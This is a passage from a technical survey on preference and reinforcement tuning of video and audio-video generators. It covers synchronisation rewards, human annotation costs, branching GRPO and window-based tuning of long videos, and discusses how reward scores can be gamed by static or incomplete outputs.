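where $\|\mathbf r\|_1$ is the sum of the scores' absolute values and $\|\mathbf r\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. This is 0 if all the scores are equal and 1 if only one of them isn't zero. For scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, it is about 0.13. TaRoS gives a score more weight if it separates the videos better than the next score in a fixed order, and if the group's average on it is high.

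With the same three rewards, TaRoS raised text alignment to −0.71 and visual quality to 3.50. In a study, 65 raters preferred the motion of the tuned videos in 48% of responses and that of the untuned videos in 19%. The study didn't include DanceGRPO, so it doesn't show how much the changing weights contributed. The main results also leave out the dynamic degree.

The same problem occurs in production models such as LongCat-Video, a large video generator from the Chinese company Meituan. According to Li and colleagues in the video-editing study, its developers reported that reward tuning made videos static and used several rewards to counteract this. Zheng and colleagues copied LongCat-Video's equal weighting of visual quality, motion quality and text alignment in one experiment. When they halved the weights of the two quality scores, SAGE-GRPO with its moving reference model scored higher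 on all three measures. The same change lowered the text-alignment score for Flow-GRPO with a fixed reference model, so the best weights depend on the training method as well as the rewards.

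## Video with sound: rewards for synchronisation

Many newer video generators produce the soundtrack together with the picture. LTX-2, an open model that several teams have tuned, has separate network branches for picture and sound, which exchange information as they denoise. The picture and sound can each be good but out of sync. For example, a gunshot may sound before the gun fires, or a voice may continue after the speaker's mouth stops moving.

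### What separate scores leave out

Suppose developers score the video $v$ with one model and the audio $a$ with another, and add the results:

$$R(v,a)=r_{\text{video}}(v)+r_{\text{audio}}(a).$$

Take two clips for the prompt "a dog barks once". The dog opens its mouth at second 1 in the first clip and at second 3 in the second, and each bark comes at the right moment. Now exchange the soundtracks. Both barks are two seconds off, but the total reward is the same:

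$$R(v_1,a_2)+R(v_2,a_1)=R(v_1,a_1)+R(v_2,a_2).$$

Scores for how well the video and the audio each match the prompt don't measure synchronisation, because each score depends on only one of the two. At least one part of the reward has to take both the video and the audio as input.

The usual reward for synchronisation is DeSync, which uses a network called Synchformer to estimate how far apart in time the sound and the picture are. Lower values are better. Another option is ImageBind, which maps images, sounds and text to points in one space. It can detect the wrong kind of sound, such as a meow from a dog, but not a bark that comes late, because a bark still matches a picture of a dog.

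### Pairs ranked on three kinds of score

*JavisDiT++* (2026) was the first paper to report preference tuning for a generator of this kind. Liu, Zheng and colleagues took 30,000 prompts, generated three clips for each and added the real recording for that prompt. They scored every clip in three ways. The audio score combined AudioBox's quality rating with ImageBind's match between sound and text. The video score combined VideoReward with the match between picture and text. The joint score combined ImageBind's match between sound and picture with Synchformer's estimate of the timing. The preferred clip in a pair had to score higher on all three. This left about 25,000 pairs, and in roughly 70% of them the preferred clip was a real recording.

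Their loss, AV-DPO, extends Flow-DPO to two outputs. Let $\Delta^v(x)$ be the generator's squared velocity error on the video of clip $x$, minus the reference model's, and $\Delta^a(x)$ the same for the audio:

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\beta_v\big[\Delta^v(x^+)-\Delta^v(x^-)\big]-\beta_a\big[\Delta^a(x^+)-\Delta^a(x^-)\big]\Big).$$

The team added the ordinary training loss, as in TangoFlux. AV-DPO treats both the picture and the sound of $x^+$ as better. If a clip wins on the average of all scores because of its picture but has the worse soundtrack, training also pushes the generator towards that soundtrack. The team tested this on 1,000 prompts. In the table, FVD measures the distance between generated and real videos, so lower is better.

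| How the team chose pairs | FVD | DeSync |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 221.3 | 0.807 |
| Average of all scores | 199.7 | 0.810 |
| Lead on all three scores | 198.5 | 0.776 |
| Lead on all three, without real recordings | 234.7 | 0.833 |

Averaging improved the picture but not the timing. DPO without real recordings made both worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the small differences between generated clips. In speech, by contrast, using real recordings as the preferred examples often raised error rates.

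The improvement in DeSync is only about 4%, and the team used Synchformer both to help rank the pairs and to measure the result. People noticed a larger difference in a blind test on 100 prompts, with three volunteers judging each comparison. The team reports that DPO produced over 25% more videos that people favoured. The volunteers gave an overall preference, so the test doesn't show how much the timing improved.

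### Sending each reward to the right branch

Reinforcement learning faces the same problem of good pictures with bad sound. In *OmniNFT*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated eight clips for each of 175 prompts with LTX-2 and calculated separate advantages for video and audio. In nearly half of the 1,400 clips, one advantage was positive and the other negative, which is about what one would expect if the two were unrelated.

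In one of their examples, a clip has a video advantage of −0.4 and an audio advantage of 0.3. A single combined advantage of −0.1 makes both slightly less likely, including the good sound. OmniNFT instead gives each branch its own advantage and adds the one for synchronisation to both:

$$\tilde A_{\text{video}}=A_{\text{video}}+A_{\text{sync}},\qquad \tilde A_{\text{audio}}=A_{\text{audio}}+A_{\text{sync}}.$$

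The rewards are VideoReward and HPSv3 for the picture, AudioBox and CLAP for the sound, and DeSync for the timing. The update rule comes from DiffusionNFT. Zhang and colleagues also weakened the video branch's influence on the early audio layers, which mostly shape the sound itself, and gave more weight to the parts of the picture most strongly linked to the sound, such as a speaker's mouth. They identified these parts using links that the generator already computes.

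| Version of LTX-2 | Visual quality | Audio quality | DeSync | JavisScore | Video matches text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 2.04 | 5.20 | 0.569 | 0.192 | 0.272 |
| One combined advantage | 3.21 | 5.52 | 0.412 | 0.185 | 0.265 |
| Separate advantages | 3.26 | 5.40 | 0.322 | 0.199 | 0.266 |
| OmniNFT, all three changes | 3.33 | 5.72 | 0.269 | 0.220 | 0.261 |

DeSync fell by more than half, but it was part of the reward. JavisScore, another measure of synchronisation that was not part of the reward, got worse with one combined advantage and better with OmniNFT, so the separate advantages probably did improve the match between sound and picture. The video matched the prompt slightly less well in every tuned version. *DreamX-Creator 1.0* (2026), a later audio-video generator, uses the same division of rewards, along with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model.

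A synchronisation score also depends on how hard the picture is to match. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AV-GRPO*, note that sound can be easier to fit to a steady scene than to one with frequent visible events. A reward that compares such clips directly may favour uneventful videos, which would be another cause of motion collapse. Their method therefore generates one clip, keeps its soundtrack and every denoising step that produced it, then generates a group of new videos for that soundtrack and updates only the video branch. After four training steps the roles switch, and it generates a group of soundtracks for one fixed video.

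On LTX-2.3, a newer version of the generator, this lowered DeSync from 0.757 to 0.607, compared with 0.708 for a method that varied picture and sound together. The score for how well the video matched the text rose slightly, from 0.318 to 0.327, as measured by CLIP, an image-text model that was also part of the reward.

### Asking people which clip is better

In *VA-Judger*, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,150 pairs of clips with human choices to test how well such scores predict what people like. Seven common scores, including VideoReward, AudioBox and Synchformer's offset, each picked the preferred clip in 50% to 57% of pairs. Putting all seven on the same scale and adding them together raised this to only 58.7%.

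They trained their own judge on VAPref-10K, a collection of about 10,000 human comparisons. The prompts came from descriptions of real clips from websites, films and television series. For the 9,146 training comparisons, one generator made both clips from the same prompt with different random seeds, so the differences were often subtle. Annotators chose the better clip overall and named the qualities that had decided it: the match to the prompt, the fit between sound and picture, audio quality, video quality, and completeness and coherence.

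VA-Judger is a version of Qwen3-Omni, a language model that takes video and sound as input. It first learned the format of a written comparison from about 4,400 easy pairs of clips, one from a stronger generator and one from a weaker one, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the teacher. In a trial, Gemini agreed with people on 80% of easy pairs but only 60% of hard ones, so for the hard pairs Huang and colleagues kept only the 4,436 Gemini explanations that matched the annotators' choice and reasons. In a final stage of GRPO, half of the reward was for choosing the right clip. The other half was the share of the annotators' reasons on which the judge also scored the right clip higher.

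The finished judge chose the preferred clip in 68.4% of the 1,150 pairs. Its accuracy was 76% on easy pairs, 66% on hard pairs from familiar generators and 63% on pairs from commercial generators absent from its training. CLAP alone was 66% accurate on those commercial pairs but little better than chance on the others. The human labels clearly helped, but the judge's advantage over automatic scores may not carry over to every new generator.

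The team then tuned LTX-2 with OmniNFT's method, using VA-Judger's rewards instead of OmniNFT's. The judge compared all 28 pairs among eight clips. Its audio quality scores went to the audio branch, its video quality scores went to the video branch, and the average of the other three went to both. Twenty people chose among three versions of a clip for 200 prompts. They picked the VA-Judger version 62.3% of the time, the OmniNFT version 27.6% and the untuned one 10.1%.

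However, DeSync worsened from 0.430 to 0.592, while OmniNFT lowered it to 0.226. Direct optimisation of DeSync may explain OmniNFT's low value, as Huang and colleagues suggest, but it doesn't explain why their own version did worse than the untuned generator. The tuning method alone doesn't explain this either, because tuning with the original Qwen3-Omni as the judge lowered DeSync to 0.335. JavisScore, by contrast, improved from 0.074 to 0.230. The human comparison can't show whether synchronisation improved, because a viewer may prefer a clip for its picture or story even if the sound is slightly late.

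### Asking people only about timing

For *SyncReward*, Guan, Ba and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings of synchronisation for about 80,000 clips from eight generators, including Veo 3 and Kling 3.0. They rewrote the prompts so that every sound had a visible source, and removed narration and background music. Five professional annotators assessed each clip without knowing which generator had made it. They first decided whether the sound was related to the picture. If it was, they rated the synchronisation as 0 (clearly off), 1 (partial or uncertain) or 2 (good).

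Raters often disagreed even on this question. On a separate test set of 1,000 clips with three raters each, two raters gave the same score only 52% to 55% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.23. But one rater gave 0 and the other 2 in only about 2% of cases, so most disagreements were by one point.

The reward model, SyncReward, first learned timing from 2.2 million real clips. It had to match each half-second of picture with the sound from the same moment. The wrong answers included sounds from other moments of the same clip, so recognising a dog, for example, was not enough to find the right sound. Guan and colleagues then froze this part and trained a small network on top of it to predict the human ratings. The table shows how often several judges ranked two clips in the same order as people.

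| Judge | Speech | Actions and impacts | Instruments | Ambient sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchformer | 60% | 68% | 62% | 71% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 65% | 61% | 59% | 71% |
| Qwen3-Omni, trained on the ratings | 79% | 79% | 77% | 83% |
| SyncReward | 85% | 80% | 79% | 86% |

These figures exclude pairs whose average ratings differ by less than 0.75, so they aren't comparable with VA-Judger's 68%. Most of the improvement seems to come from the ratings rather than the design, since Qwen3-Omni gained 12 to 18 points from them. SyncReward is a much smaller model and scores higher still, with its largest lead on speech.

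Guan and colleagues tuned LTX-2.3 with several rewards and had people compare the results on synchronisation alone. The preference score was 32% for the untuned generator, 45% after tuning on Synchformer and 66% after tuning on SyncReward. Guan and colleagues call these scores provisional. DeSync was almost identical for the two tuned versions, at 0.185 and 0.187, so it did not reflect the difference that people noticed. Using SyncReward to choose the best of 16 clips from the untuned generator scored 64%, nearly as high as tuning on it.

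### Better timing and a missing instrument

Tuning with a reward for timing alone can remove something the prompt asked for. In one of the team's examples, the prompt asked for a singer and an instrument. After tuning, the voice fitted the visible singer better and the SyncReward score rose from 0.62 to 1.63, but the instrument had disappeared.

SyncReward doesn't take the prompt as input, so it can't penalise the omission. Leaving out an instrument may even raise the reward, because it removes a possible source of timing errors. The training also had no KL penalty. Guan and colleagues recommend combining synchronisation rewards with others that preserve what the prompt asks for. They don't report how often such omissions occur, and they told raters in their human comparison to ignore how faithfully the picture followed the prompt, which partly hides the problem.

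AV-GRPO has a similar safeguard for sound. If a group's average CLAP score falls below a threshold, Xu and colleagues train the audio branch on CLAP alone for that group, so better timing can't make up for a soundtrack that ignores the prompt. The average CLAP score rose from 0.408 to 0.468 in their main results. CLAP is still weak on quieter sounds, so its score might well not reflect a missing instrument when there is a loud voice.

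### Pairs made by misaligning real clips

In *SyncDPO*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) also made preference pairs without a judge. They used real clips as the preferred examples and copies with damaged timing as the rejected ones, much as Tango 2's developers altered captions. They tested this on the generator Ovi with five kinds of damage, each applied to either the picture or the sound. The lip distance in the table compares mouth movements with speech, and lower is better for both measures.

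| Rejected copy | Lip distance | DeSync, ambient sound |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned generator | 8.15 | 0.80 |
| Speed changed to between 0.5 and 1.5 times | 7.96 | 0.49 |
| Picture or sound taken from another clip | 7.92 | 0.54 |
| Picture or sound shifted by up to 2.5 seconds | 8.33 | 0.54 |
| 10% to 30% of picture or sound masked | 8.61 | 0.93 |
| Picture or sound generated by Ovi | 8.04 | 0.49 |

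Shifting the sound made lip movement worse, although it seems the most direct way to imitate bad timing. Cheng and colleagues suggest that generated speech is rarely off by a constant delay. Masking failed on both measures, probably because a silent gap or a frozen picture is a fault in itself. When the soundtrack comes from another clip, picture and sound are both real and only their combination is wrong, which scores that rate them separately can't detect.

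SyncDPO uses the first two kinds of damage. It starts with equal shares of each and gradually moves towards changes of speed, which are harder to notice. The team compared it with supervised tuning on real clips and with plain DPO, for which they generated three clips per prompt and used DeSync to pick the best and worst. All three methods used prompts or clips from a general video collection, separate from the four test sets:

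| Method | Lip distance (LRS2) | DeSync (AVSync15) | DeSync (GreatestHits) | DeSync (VABench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 8.15 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Supervised tuning | 8.20 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Plain DPO | 8.19 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| SyncDPO | 7.83 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

Neither alternative improved lip movement, and supervised tuning also made the timing worse on AVSync15, a set of ambient sounds. SyncDPO did best on every test, including when the team trained on clips like those in the tests. Although plain DPO had the advantage of using DeSync to choose its pairs, SyncDPO achieved lower DeSync values without using it.

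SyncDPO also differs from plain DPO in that its preferred clips are real rather than generated. Real recordings mattered a lot for JavisDiT++, so they may explain part of SyncDPO's lead. They can't explain all of it, because supervised tuning also used real clips and did worse.

SyncDPO hardly changed how well the picture or the sound matched the prompt, perhaps because every preferred clip is a real recording that fits its description. Its effect on video quality was less consistent. On GreatestHits, which shows people hitting and scratching objects, FVD worsened from 353 to 383, whereas supervised tuning improved it to 322.

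Ten annotators also compared SyncDPO with supervised tuning on 40 prompts where the untuned generator had clearly failed, and they preferred SyncDPO's timing. The test didn't include plain DPO, so the comparison between SyncDPO and plain DPO uses only automatic measures.

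## Long outputs: the cost of judging and of training

Most clips in the cases so far last between 5 and 30 seconds. People need more time to judge longer outputs, and tuning needs more computing time and memory to produce enough of them for each update.

### Hours of listening and viewing

The table shows how long one person would need to play every clip once.

| Data | Hours | Time per usable pair |
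|---|---|---|
| MusicRL: 300,000 pairs of 20-second clips | 3,333 | 40 seconds |
| VideoReward: 182,000 pairs of five-second videos | 506 | 10 seconds |
| StepAudio 3: 8,000 songs, about 2,000 pairs | 400 | 12 minutes |

The last row assumes three-minute songs. At StepAudio's maximum of 5 minutes 30 seconds, the figures rise to 733 hours in total and 22 minutes per pair. The time per pair is so high because the team kept only one of the six pairs in each group of four songs. Keeping all six would reduce it to two minutes for three-minute songs, but the labels would be noisier.

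Minute-long videos would also be expensive to compare. If the Kling team's videos had lasted a minute, watching every pair once would take about 6,070 hours, and watching each pair three times, as the team's annotation required, would take 18,200. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the three viewings would cost $364,000, compared with about $30,000 for the five-second videos. Both costs exclude replays, which are likely when an annotator has to judge picture, motion and text match separately.

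### How far annotators agree

More listening doesn't help much if people disagree about what they hear. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, had five annotators label videos in two ways, by comparing pairs and by giving single videos a pass or a fail. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{P-P_{\text{chance}}}{1-P_{\text{chance}}},$$

where $P$ is the observed rate of agreement. The table sets their results beside figures from earlier cases. For the first three rows, it assumes that guessing would give 50% agreement.

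| What people judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two images (ImageReward) | 65% | 0.30 |
| Two music clips from one generator (MusicRL) | 60% | 0.20 |
| Musicality of two pieces (CMI-Pref) | 75% | 0.50 |
| Timing of sound and picture, three levels (SyncReward) | 52–55% | 0.23 |
| Two videos (Lian and colleagues) | 55% | 0.35 |
| One video, pass or fail (Lian and colleagues) | 77% | 0.49 |

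The raw percentages in the last two rows exaggerate the advantage of pass or fail over comparisons. If they are averages over pairs of annotators, the formula gives chance agreement of 30% for comparisons and 55% for single videos. A rate of 30% requires at least four possible answers, so the annotators could probably choose something like "both good" or "both bad" as well as A or B. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and it is still higher for pass or fail.

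Developers can reduce noise by asking several people about each pair. If a MusicRL listener picks the more popular clip 72% of the time, a majority of three picks it 81% of the time, but this takes three times as much listening. That extra time may be better spent on new pairs, since reversing a fifth of the labels in the DenseDPO experiments did less harm than losing half of them.

### Pass or fail on single videos

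Lian and colleagues labelled 250,000 videos made from 20,000 prompts. Annotators checked each video against a specific criterion, such as whether it obeys physics or a body is deformed. At five seconds a video, watching them all once would take about 350 hours.

The team then paired passes with fails, even when the two videos came from different prompts. If half the videos pass, 250,000 labels give 15.6 billion possible pairs, though most of these repeat the same information. Pairing across prompts made the reward model about as accurate as pairing within them. It can also use every label, while pairing within prompts can't use a prompt that has only one video or one whose videos all pass.

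Pairing videos across prompts also brings in differences between the prompts. A video of a quiet lake will pass a check for deformed bodies more often than a video of a gymnast. The reward model could therefore learn to score calm scenes higher, and during tuning it might then give the highest score to the gymnast video with the least movement. The main results don't include a measure of movement.

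A pass also gives no information about which of two good videos is better. With the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, the reward model can give some passes much higher scores than others for accidental reasons. The team therefore added pairs of two passes and treated them as ties, with the loss

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2 points.

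This affects the advantages in GRPO. Suppose three videos pass and one fails, and the reward model scores them 3, 3, 6 and 0. The advantages are 0, 0, 1.4 and −1.4, so GRPO reinforces only the video that scored 6. If training the reward model on ties changes the scores to 4, 4, 4.3 and 0, the advantages become 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and −1.7, and all three good videos become more likely.

Adding ties raised the reward model's accuracy only from 77.6% to 78.3%, but it had a larger effect on the tuned generator. The team tuned HunyuanVideo with DanceGRPO and used VBench-2.0 to measure how natural the people in its videos looked. The score was 0.843 before tuning, 0.869 with the ordinary reward model and 0.900 with the one trained on ties. VideoReward's motion score also rose most with the model trained on ties, but that score can rise as videos become still. Less movement might also make bodies look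 more natural.

Length creates another problem for pass-or-fail labels. Suppose each five-second stretch of a video passes 90% of the time, independently of the others, and the video passes only if every stretch does. A one-minute video then passes 28% of the time. If each stretch passes 70% of the time, only 1.4% of one-minute videos pass, so almost all of them get the same label. A fail also doesn't show which stretch caused it. Second-by-second labels, as in DenseDPO, avoid both problems but take more time per video.

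### Smaller batches and automatic judges

Another way to reduce the judging is to collect fewer labels, always on the current generator's output. The Korean speech experiment used 200 pairs per round, or a little over half an hour of listening. The same number of pairs would take nearly seven hours with one-minute videos and 20 hours with three-minute songs. Fresh pairs show the generator's current mistakes, but small batches make the result less certain, as they did in the speech experiment.

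Automatic judges save most of the hours people would spend judging outputs, as they did for TangoFlux and DenseDPO, but developers then have to accept the judges' faults. Cutting a long output into pieces can make the judgments more accurate, but the judge then can't see the order of events across pieces.

### Sharing the early denoising steps

Generating the outputs takes just as much compute when the judge is automatic. GRPO compares finished outputs for the same prompt, so it needs a group of them before it can calculate advantages. With DanceGRPO's settings, each round requires 384 videos. At 20 denoising steps each, that is 7,680 passes through the generator before the weights change, and each pass takes longer for a longer video.

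Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BranchGRPO*, reduced the number of passes by letting the outputs in a group share their early steps. Sampling starts from one noise sample and splits in two at steps 0, 3, 6 and 9 of 20, which gives 16 finished outputs. The number of passes is about

$$2\times3+4\times3+8\times3+16\times11=218,$$

compared with 320 for 16 separate outputs. At each split, the two branches get different random noise. Each branch on its own follows the same distribution as an ordinary sampling step, so sharing doesn't change what the generator produces on average.

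The tree also helps to identify which denoising steps raised the score, though not which seconds of the video did. Suppose the first split leads to two outputs on the left, scoring 6 and 4, and two on the right, scoring 5 and 1. The group average is 4, so ordinary GRPO reinforces every step behind the output that scored 5. BranchGRPO first averages the scores under each branch, which gives 5 on the left and 3 on the right. It therefore discourages the early step that led right and reinforces only the later steps behind the 5. This example weights the outputs equally, but by default BranchGRPO weights them by how probable each path was.

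The team measured speed and quality on the image generator Flux:

| Method | Seconds per round | HPSv2.1 (the reward) |
|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO, all steps | 698 | 0.360 |
| DanceGRPO, 60% of steps | 469 | 0.353 |
| BranchGRPO | 493 | 0.363 |
| BranchGRPO, skipping some updates | 314 | 0.369 |
| BranchGRPO, adding noise at fewer steps | 148 | 0.363 |

Branching alone was slightly slower than DanceGRPO's usual setting of 60% of steps. The large savings came from combining branching with fewer updates, although branching helped keep the reward high. Branching matters more for large groups. With 81 outputs, a training step took 680 seconds instead of more than 3,500.

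On the small Wan video generator, a round took about 8 minutes, compared with 20 for DanceGRPO, and the final reward was higher. That reward was VideoReward's motion score, so the experiment is good evidence of faster training but not of better movement.

Developers can also vary the number of samples by prompt. In their survey of GRPO, Liu and colleagues describe SuperFlow, which generates more outputs for prompts whose scores vary widely and fewer for the rest. On images, it needed 5% to 56% of the original number of training steps.

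None of this changes the length of the outputs. In BranchGRPO, the reward model still has to score all 16 full-length videos.

### Tuning one window of a long video

Some video generators produce a clip one short stretch at a time. They finish each stretch in a few denoising steps, store an internal summary of it, and use that summary to generate the next. Developers usually train them to imitate a slower generator that works on the whole clip at once. *Astrolabe* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to share earlier seconds of video instead of earlier denoising steps.

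Each round focuses on one window of the video. The generator produces everything before the window once, then produces 24 versions of the window, all continuing from the same memory. If the window is the last five seconds of a one-minute video, this requires generating $55+24\times5=175$ seconds of footage, compared with 1,440 seconds for 24 separate videos.

The reward model scores only the windows. The update comes from DiffusionNFT. Let $v$ be the velocity that leads to a clip and $v_{\text{old}}$ the prediction of a slightly older copy of the generator. The clip's standing in its group gives a number $\tilde r$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average clip. At the team's settings, the loss is

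$$\tilde r\,\|v_\theta-v\|^2+(1-\tilde r)\,\|(2v_{\text{old}}-v_\theta)-v\|^2.$$

The second term contains the mirror image of the current prediction, on the opposite side of the old one. For a single clip, the loss is lowest at

$$v_\theta=v_{\text{old}}+(2\tilde r-1)(v-v_{\text{old}}).$$

The prediction moves halfway towards the clip when $\tilde r=0.75$, the same distance away from it when $\tilde r=0.25$, and not at all when $\tilde r=0.5$.

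Peak memory doesn't grow with the length of the video, because the generator keeps only three frames from the beginning and a fixed number of recent ones (21 or 15, depending on the model). The method also treats everything before the window as fixed, so the gradient passes only through the window. For 30-second videos, training used 54 GB, compared with 96 GB when every candidate had its own history and 112 GB when the gradient also passed through the shared history. Doing both required more than 140 GB and ran out of memory. Computing time still grows with length, because the generator must produce everything before the window.

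Astrolabe combines three rewards. The visual reward is the average HPSv3 score of the best 30% of frames. VideoReward supplies the motion reward, from a greyscale copy of the clip, and the text reward, from the colour version. The team tested each on a generator called Causal Forcing:

| Reward | HPSv3 | Motion | Text match | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9.48 | 1.69 | −0.015 | 84.0 |
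| visual only | 10.92 | 1.58 | −0.075 | 83.2 |
| motion only | 9.31 | 1.82 | −0.058 | 83.7 |
| text only | 9.42 | 1.62 | 0.082 | 84.3 |
| all three | 10.84 | 1.80 | 0.065 | 84.5 |

Training on the visual reward alone produced static videos, and the motion score fell. In the GraftOOD experiments, by contrast, the motion score rose as movement disappeared. The greyscale input may have helped the score reflect the loss of movement. Training on all three rewards together brought each score close to the level it reached when the model was trained on that reward alone.

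The team also applied the KL penalty only to suspicious clips, which rank much higher on the main reward than on the other rewards. With a uniform penalty, the HPSv3 score reached only 10.52.

On 30-second videos, tuning raised the total VBench scores of three generators by 0.4 to 1.4 points. HPSv3 scores rose by more than a point for all three, but HPSv3 was one of the rewards used in tuning. Both scores are automatic, and the main results don't list dynamic degree separately.

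### Scoring the window or the whole video

A window can look good and still cause errors in later windows. If a cyclist leaves the frame at the end of one window, the generator may bring back a different cyclist in the next. *AR-CoPO* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also varies one piece at a time, but it finishes the video from each version and scores the whole video. Every version uses the same random noise outside the chosen piece, so any difference in score must come from that piece and its effects on what follows.

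For 24 versions of a five-second piece in the middle of a one-minute video, AR-CoPO would have to generate about 810 seconds of footage, compared with about 150 for Astrolabe. In both methods, the gradient passes only through the chosen piece.

He and colleagues vary the starting noise. In their tests on Self-Forcing, a four-step video generator, changing this noise altered the video a great deal, while changing the noise added between steps made almost no visible difference. DanceGRPO-style training, which keeps the starting noise fixed, failed to raise the reward.

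Scoring the whole video did not prevent reward hacking. When the team rewarded text match alone, that score rose from 2.28 to 2.63, but the motion score fell from 1.68 to 0.25 and the videos jumped between frames. When it rewarded all three VideoReward scores, their total rose from 7.76 to 8.51, but the VBench total fell slightly, from 82.15 to 81.99. The team therefore combined this version with a more conservative one trained on a fixed set of outputs. The combination scored 8.22 on VideoReward and 82.17 on VBench. The main results don't include minute-long videos, so they don't show whether scoring the whole video helps with problems that build up slowly.

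A whole-video score could also show where to concentrate training. *Stream-R1* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradient of VideoReward-style scores to find the frames and regions where a small change would alter the score most, and gives these more weight in training. The method needs no second-by-second labels. But the regions that most affect the reward model's score may not contain the faults a viewer would notice.

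*RAVEN* (Lu, Zuo and Deng, 2026) lets the gradient from later pieces reach the summaries the generator stored earlier, so an error in a late piece can improve what it stores, whereas Astrolabe treats this memory as fixed. RAVEN does this while training the generator to imitate a slower one, before any reward is used. Compared with fixed memory, it raised the VBench total from 84.1 to 85.2 and a separate model's rating of movement from 2.35 to 2.95. Both versions gave later pieces more weight in the loss. With equal weights, RAVEN's VBench total was only 83.8.

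Adding GRPO afterwards raised the total to 85.5 and barely changed movement. Lu and colleagues also found that putting too much weight on visual quality or text match encouraged static videos, while putting too much on motion harmed visual quality and text match.

### Whether short windows reveal drift

Drift is the change that builds up as a generator continues from its own output. Some of it is visible in a short window. If the picture is blurred or garish by second 50, a reward model can give that window a low score, and training on late windows can correct the drift.

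Other drift is visible only when you compare windows that are far apart. Suppose the colours become 2% stronger in each five-second window. No window looks much different from the one before, but after 12 windows the colours are 27% stronger. A face can change just as gradually. If each window's score depends only on that window and the prompt, a one-minute video that ends with a different person can score as high as one that keeps the same person throughout.

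Zhang and colleagues measured part of this in 60-second videos made from six prompts, one for every ten seconds. They used CLIP, an image-text model, to score how well each ten-second stretch matched its prompt.

| Generator | First 10 seconds | Last 10 seconds | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Forcing | 26.24 | 21.07 | 5.17 |
| Self-Forcing, tuned | 26.42 | 21.50 | 4.92 |
| Causal Forcing | 26.45 | 22.45 | 4.00 |
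| Causal Forcing, tuned | 26.58 | 22.90 | 3.68 |
| LongLive | 26.63 | 24.11 | 2.52 |
| LongLive, tuned | 26.80 | 24.60 | 2.20 |

Tuning reduced the drop by only 5% to 13%, and in 6 of the 18 stretches the tuned generator scored lower than the untuned one. The choice of generator mattered far more than tuning. LongLive, a generator built for long videos, lost about half as much before tuning as Self-Forcing did after tuning. Part of the drop may come from prompt changes rather than drift.

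CLIP doesn't measure whether a person or place stays the same throughout a video. A separate consistency score changed by a quarter of a point or less, rising for two generators and falling for Causal Forcing. Zhang and colleagues interpret the gains on 30-second videos as carrying over from tuning on short ones, so the results don't isolate what training on late windows adds. They acknowledge that current reward models are poor at judging cause and effect over a minute, and that tuning can't correct errors the reward model misses.

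In *Reward-Forcing*, Zhang and colleagues scored only the last frame. When they scored random frames instead, the amount of motion fell by more than ten percentage points. In a long video, scoring only the last frame would check for accumulated damage with less computation, since blur or colour shifts should be worst there. But the score doesn't depend on the first frame, so it could miss a change in a person's face.

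Video Consistency Distance compares later frames with the first, but it gives the last frames so little weight that it would miss most drift late in the video.
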